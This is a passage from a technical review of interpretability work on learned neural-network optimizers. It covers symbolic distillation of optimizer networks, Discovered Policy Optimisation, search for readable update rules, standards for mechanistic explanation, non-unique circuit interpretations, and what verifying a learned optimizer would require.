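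The researchers also removed the curvature reduction from the RMSProp flow but kept its adaptive step sizes. The altered flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. This is good evidence that curvature reduction contributes to RMSProp's speed, because the experiment tests the effect directly in a model that predicts real runs well.

The predictions get worse at high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. They tend to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error, and less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent. The networks were small because the flows take a lot of computation. All the runs used the full training set at every step, and the theory doesn't yet cover training on random samples of it. RMSProp has no momentum, so the results don't directly apply to Adam or to a GRU that has learned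 momentum.

When training oscillates and gradients alternate in sign, the GRUs in the 2021 study may barely lower their learning rates. They may therefore lack RMSProp's way of stabilizing itself and depend more on saturation, as the one-unit optimizer does. The two moons network is small enough for researchers to measure its sharpness throughout a run and compare it with the limit for the linearized GRU. If the sharpness rose to that limit and stayed there, the GRU's decay rates and learning rates would affect both which region of the loss the network ends up in and how fast it gets there.

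## Turning a learned optimizer into a formula

Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested distilling the mechanisms they had found into a new, compact optimizer. Such a formula would take little compute to run and would test their analysis. If a few lines of arithmetic trained models as well as the GRU did, the mechanisms in those lines would be enough to explain the GRU's performance. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) pursued the same goal for other learned optimizers with a different method, symbolic distillation. They ignored the network's hidden state and used a program to search for an equation that reproduces its outputs.

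### How symbolic distillation works

Researchers run the trained optimizer on its usual tasks and record the gradients it receives and the steps it takes. Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 such samples. A genetic-programming algorithm then starts with a population of 200 candidate equations. It changes them at random, for example by swapping an operator or adjusting a constant, and keeps the ones that best predict the recorded steps. The equations' building blocks include arithmetic, powers, exponentials and S-shaped functions such as $\tanh$.

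Each equation also has a complexity score, which grows with the number and variety of its operators and inputs. The search returns equations ranging from short ones that fit roughly to longer ones that fit more closely. It took about five hours on an ordinary processor. Searching directly for a good optimizer would take far more computation, because each candidate would need its own training run.

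An equation has no hidden state, so Zheng and colleagues give it the 20 most recent gradients instead. Under a constant gradient, momentum gets 12% of its velocity from gradients older than those 20 if its decay rate is 0.9, and 82% if it is 0.99. The MNIST optimizer in the 2021 study can use its line of fixed points to hold a learning rate for the rest of the run, which no function of the last 20 gradients can do.

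### Reading an example

One equation comes from the LSTM design of Andrychowicz and colleagues, meta-trained on small digit classifiers:

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)}\left(\operatorname{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\Big) - 1\right)$$

The function $\operatorname{erfc}(z) - 1$ falls from 1 to −1 along an S-shaped curve, so it limits the size of the step, much as saturation does in a GRU. The factor in front is a schedule that is close to $(2t)^{-0.835}$ for large $t$, and the largest possible step falls from about 0.006 at step 1 to 0.00016 at step 100. The equation takes the step number $t$ as an input, but the LSTM receives only gradients, so any schedule of its own must come from its hidden state.

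Zheng and colleagues label the sum "momentum". For small gradients, it is a weighted sum of past gradients, as in momentum. But they don't report the values of $c_i$, so readers can't check whether the weights decay at a steady rate.

The paper also groups $\sinh$ with $\operatorname{erfc}$ and $\tanh$ as operations that resemble normalization or clipping, but $\sinh$ amplifies large values. The method rescales gradients to a variance of 1, and a gradient of 3 becomes about 10 under $\sinh$ and 0.995 under $\tanh$. Unless the $c_i$ are large, a big current gradient therefore overrides the stored history, which doesn't happen in momentum or clipping. This could be a real property of the LSTM or an artifact of a poor fit.

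### How close is the fit?

The measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's steps that the equation reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the network's steps}}$$

Zheng and colleagues first tried to recover hand-written rules from their inputs and outputs, using gradients from training an image classifier. They recovered gradient descent exactly, with an $R^2$ of 1.0. For momentum, the $R^2$ was 0.97, and the recovered weights on the four previous gradients were 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, compared with exact values of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.130. For Adam, it was 0.89, but the recovered equation contained inverse hyperbolic sines, which Adam doesn't have. The momentum test was easy because, with a decay rate of 0.6, old gradients stop mattering long before the 20-step window ends.

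On two smaller tasks, the fit scored only 0.25 and 0.31 for Adam, 0.46 and 0.54 for the LSTM that receives raw gradients, and 0.93 or 0.94 for learned optimizers with Adam-like inputs. Zheng and colleagues take these results as evidence that the fit is reliable, but it is reliable only for the optimizers with Adam-like inputs.

The equation used in the largest tests has an $R^2$ of 0.88. If the steps average zero, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 35% of the typical step. The same $R^2$ can lead to very different total errors, depending on how the individual errors combine. Over 1,000 steps, independent errors partly cancel and add up to about 11 typical steps, while errors that all point the same way add up to about 350.

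The errors also affect stability. An equation that makes every step 35% too short has an $R^2$ of 0.88, and the effect is the same as lowering the learning rate. An equation that makes every step 35% too long has the same $R^2$ but can make the optimizer diverge. For example, on a quadratic with curvature $c$, gradient descent with a learning rate of $1.6/c$ reduces the distance from the minimum to 60% of its previous value at each step. With steps 35% longer, the distance grows by 16% per step.

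Large steps also dominate the score. Suppose the recorded steps have a typical size of 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. An equation that is exact for the first half and returns zero for the second has an $R^2$ of 0.99, although it would stop training halfway through.

### Running the formulas as optimizers

It is therefore more informative to run an equation as an optimizer. Zheng and colleagues did this with networks meta-trained on one digit classifier and tested on a deeper one:

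| Learned optimizer | Loss with the network | Loss with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with raw gradients and improved meta-training | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| LSTM with two Adam-like inputs | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Smaller LSTM with three Adam-like inputs | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The losses vary a lot between runs, with a spread of 0.16 to 0.19 in the first row and about 0.05 in the last. Still, the pattern matches the $R^2$ scores: distillation works best when the network receives inputs that people designed. For the last network, the equation is

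$$\Delta x_t = -\sum_{q}\sum_{\tau=0}^{L} W_{q,\tau}\,\gamma\tanh(q_{t-\tau}/\gamma)$$

Here $q$ runs over the three inputs: Adam's ratio, the current gradient divided by the same denominator, and a version of Adam's ratio with trainable exponents. The equation limits the size of each and adds up their recent values. Adam's running averages already provide long memory and adapt to gradient size, so the equation doesn't have to.

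The longest test trained ResNet-50, a classifier with 23.5 million parameters, for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, or about 78,000 steps. Equations from the smaller LSTM reached accuracies of 91.3% to 94.4%, depending on the meta-training task. Those from the LSTM with raw gradients reached 13.4%, 70.0% and 83.2%. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the original networks at this size because they need too much memory, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from accumulated fitting errors and how much from networks that would have done badly on this task themselves.

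They then retrained the equations' coefficients on ResNet-50, which took up to 20 hours. The best equation reached 95.5%, compared with 95.31% for the best momentum setting in their table. This is a good result for a practical optimizer, but the retrained equation no longer describes the learned optimizer it came from.

### Memory length and mapping complexity

Zheng and colleagues also propose two measures for comparing learned optimizers. The "temporal perception field" is the average age of the gradients that an equation uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

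$$\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} i\,|c_i|}{\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} |c_i|}$$

With a window of $T = 20$, the result can't exceed 19, which it reaches only if all the weight is on the oldest gradient. Yet the reported values are 25.2 for the LSTM with raw gradients and 27.4 for the version with improved meta-training. Under the published definition, these values need windows of at least 27 and 29 steps. Zheng and colleagues say the window is 20 steps unless otherwise specified, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The values are averages over three tasks, and the equations they print for the raw-gradient LSTM on two of those tasks reach back only two and four steps. They may have used a longer window or a different formula for this measure.

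Even a correct calculation would reveal little about long memories, because it uses a 20-step window. Without a window, the measure is 9 for momentum with a decay rate of 0.9 and 99 for a decay rate of 0.99. With the window, these values fall to about 6.2 and 9.2.

The result also depends on which equation the researchers choose. For the LSTM with raw gradients, they print one equation that uses hyperbolic functions and goes back four steps, with an $R^2$ of 0.54, and another that omits those functions and goes back seven steps, with an $R^2$ of 0.53.

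"Mapping complexity" is the complexity score of the simplest equation that stays within a chosen error of the network. It is 182.9 for the LSTM with raw gradients, 220.6 with improved meta-training, and 67.0 for the small LSTM with Adam-like inputs. Zheng and colleagues approximate momentum's complexity as $n^2/2$, where $n$ is the number of steps after which 5% of a gradient's contribution remains. At a decay rate of 0.9, $n$ is about 28, so the complexity is about 400. By this measure, momentum is almost twice as complex as the most complex LSTM in the study, although it needs only one stored number and two lines of arithmetic. An equation without a state can represent momentum's memory only term by term, so the score depends on this restriction as well as on the optimizer.

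Both measures also leave out any memory in the inputs. Adam, for example, has a memory length of 0 and a complexity of 1 because its averaged ratio counts as an input. Zheng and colleagues describe the measures as a pilot effort and acknowledge that they don't account for what the inputs contain.

### Interpretability as familiarity

Zheng and colleagues define the interpretability of a learned optimizer as how well its behavior matches existing knowledge about optimization, or how well practitioners can understand it. By the first criterion, a network that only rediscovered momentum would be highly interpretable, and one that used a simple but new mechanism would not. The second criterion allows for new mechanisms, but in practice the researchers interpret their equations by looking for known techniques. They seem to have missed the role of $\sinh$ for this reason.

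The search can also miss unfamiliar behavior. In the 2021 study, the MNIST optimizer takes smaller steps when gradients are very large. An equation needs extra terms to reproduce this, such as a difference of two $\tanh$ functions. If few recorded gradients are that large, these terms barely improve $R^2$ but raise the complexity score, so the search will probably return a shorter equation that levels off at large gradients, like ordinary clipping.

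### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) nevertheless produced a new reinforcement learning rule by inspecting a learned objective, which determines what an agent tries to improve at each update. A conventional optimizer still computes the parameter changes.

Their starting point was PPO, a widely used hand-written algorithm. Let $r$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. PPO rewards the agent for increasing $rA$ but subtracts a penalty:

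$$\max\Big(0,\ \big[r - \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big]A\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $A = 1$, raising $r$ from 1.2 to 1.5 increases both $rA$ and the penalty by 0.3, so the agent gains nothing from raising the probability further.

Lu and colleagues added a neural network's output to this penalty and meta-trained the network to maximize the agent's final performance. If PPO's penalty had been optimal, the network could have learned to output zero. They designed the network so that the combined penalty is never negative and both its value and its slope are zero at $r = 1$. Under these conditions, the theory of mirror learning guarantees that the agent improves with each update and converges to an optimal policy. In practice, agents only approximate the updates the theory assumes.

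The learned penalty depends only on $r$ and $A$ and has no memory, so a single heat map can show the objective over the whole relevant range. Lu and colleagues used few inputs partly to make this analysis possible. A second network, meta-trained without starting from PPO's penalty, still learned to remove the incentive at a particular value of $r$, much as PPO does. The network that started from PPO learned "rollback", a feature PPO lacks, which the researchers describe as optimism about actions that earned low rewards in the past.

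The researchers wrote the features they saw in the learned network into a closed formula with two constants and named it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). On simulated robots, both the network and the formula outperformed PPO, including in environments not used in meta-training. The formula works without the network, which confirms that the features are useful, but the network may also do things the formula doesn't capture.

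### The 2025 comparison

Goldie and colleagues later tested automatic symbolic distillation on the same kind of objective, and the resulting formulas did about as well as the networks. For learned optimizers, the method failed as the number of inputs grew. It struggled with an optimizer that had eight inputs. With OPEN, which has about 20, it failed completely, even in a version of OPEN without a hidden state. One of the distilled formulas, with its constants combined, is

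$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,\xi\,\tanh\big(e^{|\log m|}\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise and $\log m$ is an input based on the size of a slow running average of the gradient. The $\tanh$ term always lies between 0.76 and 1. The formula therefore returns nearly the same value, plus noise, for every parameter, whichever way its gradient points. It is short and easy to read, but it contains almost nothing of what OPEN learned.

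Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt symbolic distillation for networks with a hidden state. With a 20-step window, 19 or 20 inputs per step become at least 380 variables, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with formula length.

Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose algorithms as code, starting from a hand-written one. This requires tens of evaluations, whereas the search that produced Lion evaluated 30,000 programs in a single run. For the optimizer with eight inputs, the proposed programs beat every other approach. For the version of OPEN with a hidden state, the model's best program was very similar to Adam and outperformed the learned optimizer in new environments. But the programs failed for the version of OPEN without a hidden state, and they need a learning rate tuned for each environment. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each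 algorithm only once, so the rankings could change with another random seed.

They recommend language-model proposals over symbolic distillation in almost every case where a good starting algorithm exists. This makes sense for someone who wants a readable optimizer. But the language model never sees the trained network, so its programs can't explain what the network does.

### Searches that start from readable rules

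Two searches from 2026 also look for formulas directly, without first training a neural network as the optimizer. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, combined ingredients of known optimizers, such as running averages, into formulas of fixed depth. They tested these on ten small regression problems with three small networks each. In 25 of the 30 cases, the search found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer, with an error 44.47% lower over those cases.

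The experimental setup weakens this evidence. Training lasted only 10 epochs, and the reported error was also used to pick the winners, without repeating runs with different random seeds. In seven cases, the best standard optimizer used the largest learning rate on its grid, so a larger one might have done better. The largest learning rate tried for Adam was 0.0001, a tenth of its usual default.

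Readable rules are easy to check for problems, however. One form that recurs among the winners sets the new weight to $x' = a + b\,m'$, where $m'$ is Adam's running average of the gradient and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If this is the complete rule, then after the first update

$$x' - a = \beta_1(x - a) + b\,(1-\beta_1)\,g$$

With a negative $b$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the rule is gradient descent that also moves every weight a tenth of the way toward the same constant $a$ at each step. It settles at a minimum of the loss plus a penalty of $(x-a)^2/(2|b|)$, rather than of the loss alone. A 10-epoch test might not reveal this.

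*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) works at a much larger scale. Language-model agents write optimizers in a small typed language, in which every quantity has a declared kind, such as a matrix or a single number. Before any training, a compiler rejects programs that combine incompatible kinds. The remaining optimizers train language models of increasing size, from 50 million to 514 million parameters.

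The selected rule, RS-MR, modifies Muon. It rescales the rows of the momentum matrix before orthogonalizing it, and it shrinks the step for blocks of weights where momentum disagrees with the current gradient. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained for 3,000 steps, it reached 0.7984 bits per byte of held-out text, compared with 0.8029 for Muon and 0.8984 for AdamW. It beat Muon at every checkpoint and used 0.39% more optimizer memory. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, and the five best discovered rules differ by less than 0.0001, so their ranking means little. They also don't report the search's total computing time.

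RS-MR also divides each step by a damping factor, apart from a clipping operation:

$$1 + 0.3\,\sigma\big(\operatorname{rms}(m^2)/0.1\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{rms}$ is the root mean square over the matrix. It can't be negative, so the factor lies between 1.15 and 1.3. The factor stays close to 1.15 unless the entries of the momentum matrix approach 0.3, and gradients in models of this size are usually far smaller. One of the three mechanisms that Li and colleagues credit for RS-MR's design is therefore probably little more than a constant reduction in the learning rate. They leave the theoretical reason for RS-MR's advantage over Muon to future work.

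## Whether naming the mechanisms explains the update rule

The damping factor in RS-MR has a name and a stated purpose, but it probably does little more than lower the learning rate. Similarly, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum, clipping, schedules and adaptation in their GRUs. These mechanisms all help in hand-written optimizers, but recognizing them in a GRU doesn't show how much of its performance they account for.

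### Six standards for an explanation

An explanation of a learned optimizer can succeed in several ways, and each needs its own evidence:

- Resemblance: the behavior looks like a technique people already know.
- Sufficiency: a rule built only from the named parts performs as well as the full optimizer.
- Necessity: removing a part changes performance in the way the explanation predicts.
- Prediction: the explanation correctly forecasts what the optimizer does on new problems.
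- Measured remainder: researchers have put a number on what the named parts leave unexplained.
- Reason: there is an account of why the part helps on this task.

A linear approximation can match an optimizer near rest and still fail as an optimizer itself. For example, Adam linearized at rest resembles momentum with a learning rate of 10,000, which would diverge on almost any real problem. Whether the named mechanisms are sufficient to reproduce an optimizer also depends on what researchers compare. Two rules can reach the same loss by taking different steps, so requiring the same steps in response to the same gradients is a stricter test than requiring the same loss.

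The table applies the standards to the mechanisms in the 2021 study.

| Mechanism | Resemblance | Sufficiency | Necessity | Prediction | Remainder | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, in the optimizer that recovered it | yes | yes | implied | within its task | small, judging by loss curves | yes, from theory |
| Momentum, in the four main optimizers | yes | untested | untested | untested | not measured | general theory only |
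| Clipping | mainly on Rosenbrock | untested | untested | untested | not measured | suggested for Rosenbrock |
| Smaller steps for the largest gradients (MNIST) | none identified | untested | untested | untested | not measured | unknown |
| Schedule (linear regression, MNIST) | yes | untested | untested | untested | not measured | general practice only |
| Adaptation along the S-curve | in its effect | untested | untested | untested | not measured | suggested |
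| Adaptation along the MNIST line | in its effect | untested | untested | untested | not measured | suggested |
| Differences between layers (MNIST) | partly | untested | untested | untested | not measured | unknown |

The optimizer that recovered momentum is the only one with a mechanism that is clearly sufficient, because one of its modes, run alone, behaved almost exactly like the full GRU. This result also shows indirectly that the mode is necessary. The GRU is nearly linear, so its response to a gradient is approximately the sum of its modes' responses. Since one mode nearly reproduces that sum, the others together contribute almost nothing, and an optimizer without the main mode would hardly update the parameters.

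The other rows are mostly empty because nobody ran the experiments, though work on other systems shows that such experiments are feasible. Cohen and colleagues tested necessity by removing curvature reduction from their model of RMSProp, and found that training slowed down. Goldie and colleagues ran a similar test by removing OPEN's inputs one at a time. Lu and colleagues tested sufficiency by replacing a learned objective with a short formula.

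### One function under three descriptions

Testing the mechanisms one at a time assumes that they are separate parts. They need not be, as the one-unit optimizer shows:

$$h' = \tanh(0.9h + g), \qquad \Delta x = -0.1\,h'$$

Write $a = \tanh(0.9h)$ for the effect of the stored state and $b = \tanh(g)$ for the effect of the gradient. The addition formula for $\tanh$ then gives, with no approximation,

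$$\Delta x = -0.1\left[\,a + (1-a^2)\,\frac{b}{1+ab}\,\right]$$

Three of the study's mechanisms appear in this expression. Momentum's vertical shift is the term $-0.1a$, the step at zero gradient. Adaptation appears in the effective learning rate, $0.1(1-a^2)$, which falls as the state moves away from rest. Clipping occurs because the gradient enters through $b$, which levels off at 1. But the optimizer contains only one $\tanh$, and replacing it with a linear function would remove both clipping and adaptation, leaving ordinary momentum.

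The factor $1/(1+ab)$ has no familiar name. It weakens the response to gradients that agree with the stored direction and strengthens the response to gradients that oppose it. Suppose a steady gradient of 0.5 has brought the state to 0.853, and the parameter then overshoots the minimum and receives a gradient of −2. The optimizer moves it back by 0.084. A rule with the three named mechanisms but without this factor gives

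$$-0.1\,\big[0.646 + 0.583 \times (-0.964)\big] \approx -0.008$$

so the parameter keeps drifting the wrong way. The rule fails even though all its ingredients are exact: the shift at zero gradient, the slope at zero gradient and the clipping curve from the resting state. Accurate measurements of separate mechanisms can therefore produce a wrong optimizer when someone puts them together.

Plotting the full update function at $h = 0.853$ would have revealed the missing factor. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted such curves for several states, so their figures contain more information than their list of mechanisms, which leaves out the interaction.

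Treating the mechanisms as testable properties can still be useful. A researcher could keep the one-unit optimizer's state unchanged but replace each update function with its tangent at zero gradient. This would remove clipping from the step while preserving the shift and the changing slope. But the test changes the optimizer's input-output behavior, and no single component of the network corresponds to that change.

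### The case that the study only names familiar parts

A skeptic could argue that the study picked out whatever looked familiar in four GRUs and did not analyze the rest. The most damaging of the argument's four premises is that the study lacks a reconstruction.

The researchers calibrated their tools on known optimizers. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* introduces update functions with plots of gradient descent, clipping, momentum and RMSProp, then compares the learned curves with them. Readers who learn from these examples will tend to see shifts, slopes and flat ends. But the researchers also used the same tools to find the S-curve of fixed points and the MNIST curve that turns back at large gradients. Neither was among the reference shapes, so the method can reveal unfamiliar behavior.

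Plotting the update function is less good at revealing behavior spread over several steps. The two-unit optimizer with transient growth has a flat update function in every state, because each gradient first enters a unit that the readout doesn't use. Someone who looked only at these curves would conclude that the optimizer doesn't respond to gradients, although its response peaks six steps later. The eigenmodes would show this delayed response, but only where the linear approximation holds.

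The skeptic can also point out that linearization guarantees the form of momentum, and that bounded units guarantee that the update function flattens for large gradients. The evidence of learning is therefore in the specific values, such as the momentum coefficients and the gradient size at which the flattening begins, because neither guarantee determines them. One control would be to run the same analysis on GRUs with random weights. Any feature that appears equally often in these untrained networks would be little evidence of what meta-training does.

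The missing reconstruction is harder to answer. For the four main optimizers, nobody combined the measured momentum, clipping, schedule and adaptation into one rule and ran it. The one-unit example shows that such a rule could fail even if every measurement were correct. Researchers could express the result as the share of the GRU's lead over tuned momentum that the reconstructed rule recovers:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{momentum}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{momentum}} - L_{\text{GRU}}}$$

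Here each $L$ is the average loss over the same test problems. A value of 1 means that the named mechanisms account for the GRU's whole lead over momentum, and a value of 0 means that they do no better than momentum. If momentum had a loss of 1.0, the GRU 0.6 and the rule 0.7, the rule would recover 75% of the lead. Four mechanisms give 16 combinations, and testing each combination on 64 problems takes 1,024 runs. That is less than 1% of the 160,000 runs used to meta-train a single optimizer.

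*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) generalizes the measured remainder. It calls an interpretation faithful to within $\eta$ if its output differs from the network's by at most $\eta$ across the inputs of a task. By this definition, every network is a perfect interpretation of itself, so a small error is valuable only if the explanation is also much simpler than the network. The distilled formulas showed that a small error in single steps is not enough for optimizers either, so the loss over a whole run is a better measure.

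The skeptic's last premise comes from the researchers, who write that they lack a holistic picture of how the mechanisms work together. Their account is therefore incomplete, but not necessarily wrong. The admission does conflict with the workshop version, which calls the four mechanisms "responsible for" the optimizers' superior performance. No experiment on the main optimizers supports such a strong causal claim.

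Philosophers of science call an incomplete account of this kind a mechanism sketch. A full mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each one does, and how their organization produces the behavior from start to finish. A sketch leaves gaps, which words such as "regulates" or "adapts" can hide. For example, "The MNIST optimizer adapts its learning rate along a line of fixed points" identifies where the optimizer stores something, but not which gradients move the state along the line or whether the result helps training.

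*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations in this field to be causal and falsifiable. Some claims in the 2021 study are already falsifiable. For example, an experiment could refute the suggestion that clipping protects the Rosenbrock optimizer from the steep walls. The 2025 paper also describes "explanatory optimism", the assumption behind much interpretability research that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize well. Finding known techniques in a GRU seems to support this assumption, but the GRU's lead over tuned momentum most needs explaining. A value of $R$ close to 1 would support the assumption much better than the names alone.

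So the objection that the study only names mechanisms is wrong for the optimizer that recovered momentum. For the other four optimizers, the study also does more than name behaviors, since it locates each one in the dynamics and quantifies it. But it doesn't explain their performance until someone shows that those behaviors produce it.

### What is novel about the adaptation?

The paper's title refers to novel mechanisms as well as known ones. Synced's *Google Brain Paper Demystifies Learned Optimizers* (2020), a news report published while the paper was under review for ICLR 2021, repeated the claim of novelty. It listed a new form of learning-rate adaptation among four mechanisms that the team believed had led to the learned optimizers' better performance.

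"Novel" can refer to an effect or to the way an optimizer produces it. Lowering the learning rate after large gradients is an old effect, as the researchers acknowledge when they compare it with AdaGrad and RMSProp. They call the implementation novel because gradients move the state toward different fixed points, where the update function is flatter. The published version accordingly describes adaptation as implemented in a new way.

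A new implementation is interesting only if it is more than a change of notation. A GRU spreads momentum over many units, which no hand-written rule does. But near the resting state, a change of variables turns its slow mode into the ordinary momentum rule, so the implementation is not new in a useful sense. RMSProp is different because no change of variables can turn it into an optimizer that responds differently to the same gradients.

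The one-unit optimizer responds differently to constant and alternating gradients. Under a constant gradient of 1, its state settles at 0.952 and its effective learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.052. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the state alternates between about 0.5 and −0.5, and the effective learning rate is 0.082. RMSProp would end up with the same effective learning rate in both cases. The GRUs also respond to signed gradients, so by this test their adaptation follows a different rule from RMSProp's, not just a different way of computing the same rule.

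However, the one-unit optimizer passes the same test without any meta-training, so the novelty in the GRUs may come largely from their architecture. A different response also isn't necessarily better, since the GRUs may fail to slow down when a parameter keeps overshooting its minimum.

The paper applies the word "new" inconsistently. The workshop abstract uses it only for the adaptation, but by the same standard the schedule on linear regression is probably new too, because its implementation is also unusual. The GRU has no step counter and keeps time through the relaxation of its state. With no gradients, a hand-written schedule could reproduce the same learning rates, but in a real run gradients can disturb the GRU's timekeeping but not a step counter.

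The best candidate for a new effect is the MNIST update function, because no standard optimizer takes a smaller step when a single gradient gets larger. But the function's shape has precedents in robust statistics, and TAdam had already applied the idea of discounting extreme gradients to optimization. The 2021 study is more cautious about this curve than about learning-rate adaptation, and describes its benefit, if any, as a mystery. The title's claim is therefore justified for how the GRUs adapt their learning rates, but reading it as the discovery of a new and useful optimization technique would be a stretch.

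### More than one explanation can fit

Even if a reconstruction matched a GRU perfectly, a different account might match it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation meeting the usual criteria.

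They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of its neurons, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that played the role of the algorithms' variables. To count as a match, changing the neurons had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.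 They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction leveled off at four gates. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either.

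These are toy networks, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found similar ambiguity in pre-trained language models, where more than one group of neurons can be sufficient. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some of them must produce almost the same output, and a small difference doesn't change the answer if the model's decision has some margin. The margin argument applies less well to optimizers, because an optimizer outputs a number, with no margin to absorb errors, and small errors can accumulate over a run.

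For the linear part of a learned optimizer, there is a more encouraging result. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and make the replacements

$$J \to TJT^{-1}, \qquad b \to Tb, \qquad w^\top \to w^\top T^{-1}$$

The new optimizer has different units, but it takes the same steps for every sequence of gradients if $T$ is also applied to its initial state. Behavior alone therefore doesn't determine which units hold the velocity. In the linear approximation, momentum is still identifiable from behavior, because the response to a single gradient determines the decay rates and learning rates. Each mode's response fades as successive powers of its decay rate, and powers of different decay rates are linearly independent, so only one set of decay rates with nonzero learning rates can produce a given response exactly.

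Similar decay rates are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, one mode with a decay rate of 0.91 and a learning rate of 0.1 responds to a gradient almost exactly like two modes with decay rates of 0.90 and 0.92 and learning rates of 0.05 each. The two responses never differ by more than about 0.4% of the initial response. A claim that the MNIST optimizer uses several decay rates is meaningful, but small differences between those rates may therefore not matter for its behavior.

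The interpretation of the MNIST line is much less settled. The position on the line could reflect the size, the noise or the signed sum of a parameter's gradients, and any of the three could fit the observed separation between parameter types.

Removing a part to see whether it matters doesn't always resolve such questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone changes nothing, but removing both breaks the system. An analyst looking for the smallest sufficient circuit therefore has no basis for choosing between them. Setting one node at a time to a chosen value solves the problem, because forcing $B$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, and an explanation containing only $A$ can't account for that change.

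The Rosenbrock optimizer could have this kind of redundancy. Saturation limits its step on a steep wall, and movement along the S-curve lowers its learning rate after large gradients. If removing either mechanism alone left performance unchanged, each would look unnecessary, even though the optimizer might diverge if both were removed. A fair test would remove them separately and together.

The result also depends on what replaces a removed part. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier findings that seemingly minor choices in such experiments can strongly affect how faithful a circuit appears. To remove the MNIST line, for example, a researcher could hold every parameter's state at the center of the line, at its average position or at its starting point. Each choice fixes a different learning rate, so a drop in performance might only mean that the chosen rate was poor. Retuning the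 learning rate after the removal would separate the effect of losing adaptation from the effect of choosing a poor constant.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants a faster optimizer can likewise choose whichever accurate formula is more convenient. Having two explanations becomes a problem when they agree on the gradients researchers tested but disagree on others.

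### What a verifier would need

Someone who has to approve a learned algorithm needs to know what it will do on untested inputs. A list of mechanisms describes behavior that is present, but approval also requires ruling out other behavior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter only on rare inputs. For an optimizer, such inputs could be unusually large gradients, or an ordinary-looking sequence of gradients that moves the state into a region it never reached during the analysis.

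This risk is practical, since even learned optimizers meta-trained on thousands of tasks are often unstable on unfamiliar ones, according to *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives formal guarantees for explanations of single neurons by treating the search for an explanation as machine learning in reverse. But guarantees from learning theory usually assume that future inputs resemble the sample, and a new inner problem can produce quite different gradients.

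Bounds that hold for every input avoid this assumption, and some are easy to prove for the one-unit optimizer. No step exceeds 0.1, so the parameter can't move by more than 20 in 200 steps, whatever the gradients. The optimizer's Jacobian lies between 0 and 0.9 for every state and every gradient, so the states of two copies that receive the same gradients get at least 10% closer at each step. The states start at most 2 apart, so after 100 steps they differ by at most $2 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00005. Gradients from more than 100 steps ago therefore have almost no direct effect on the current step. The bound also proves that each constant gradient has exactly one fixed point, which a numerical search could only suggest.

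These guarantees cover only the optimizer. On a quadratic loss with curvature 40, the one-unit optimizer satisfies both bounds but cycles around the minimum forever. To guarantee convergence, a verifier must also specify a class of inner problems, for instance by limiting their curvature, and prove that the closed loop is stable for all of them.

For a GRU, the proof about memory would need a measure of distance between states that shrinks at every step, for all reachable states and all gradients. The eigenvalues at one fixed point can't provide this. On MNIST, such a proof is impossible if the points on the line are truly fixed, because two different states on the line never get closer when the gradient is zero. A verifier would instead need to bound how far gradients can move the state along the line, then check that every learning rate within that range is safe.
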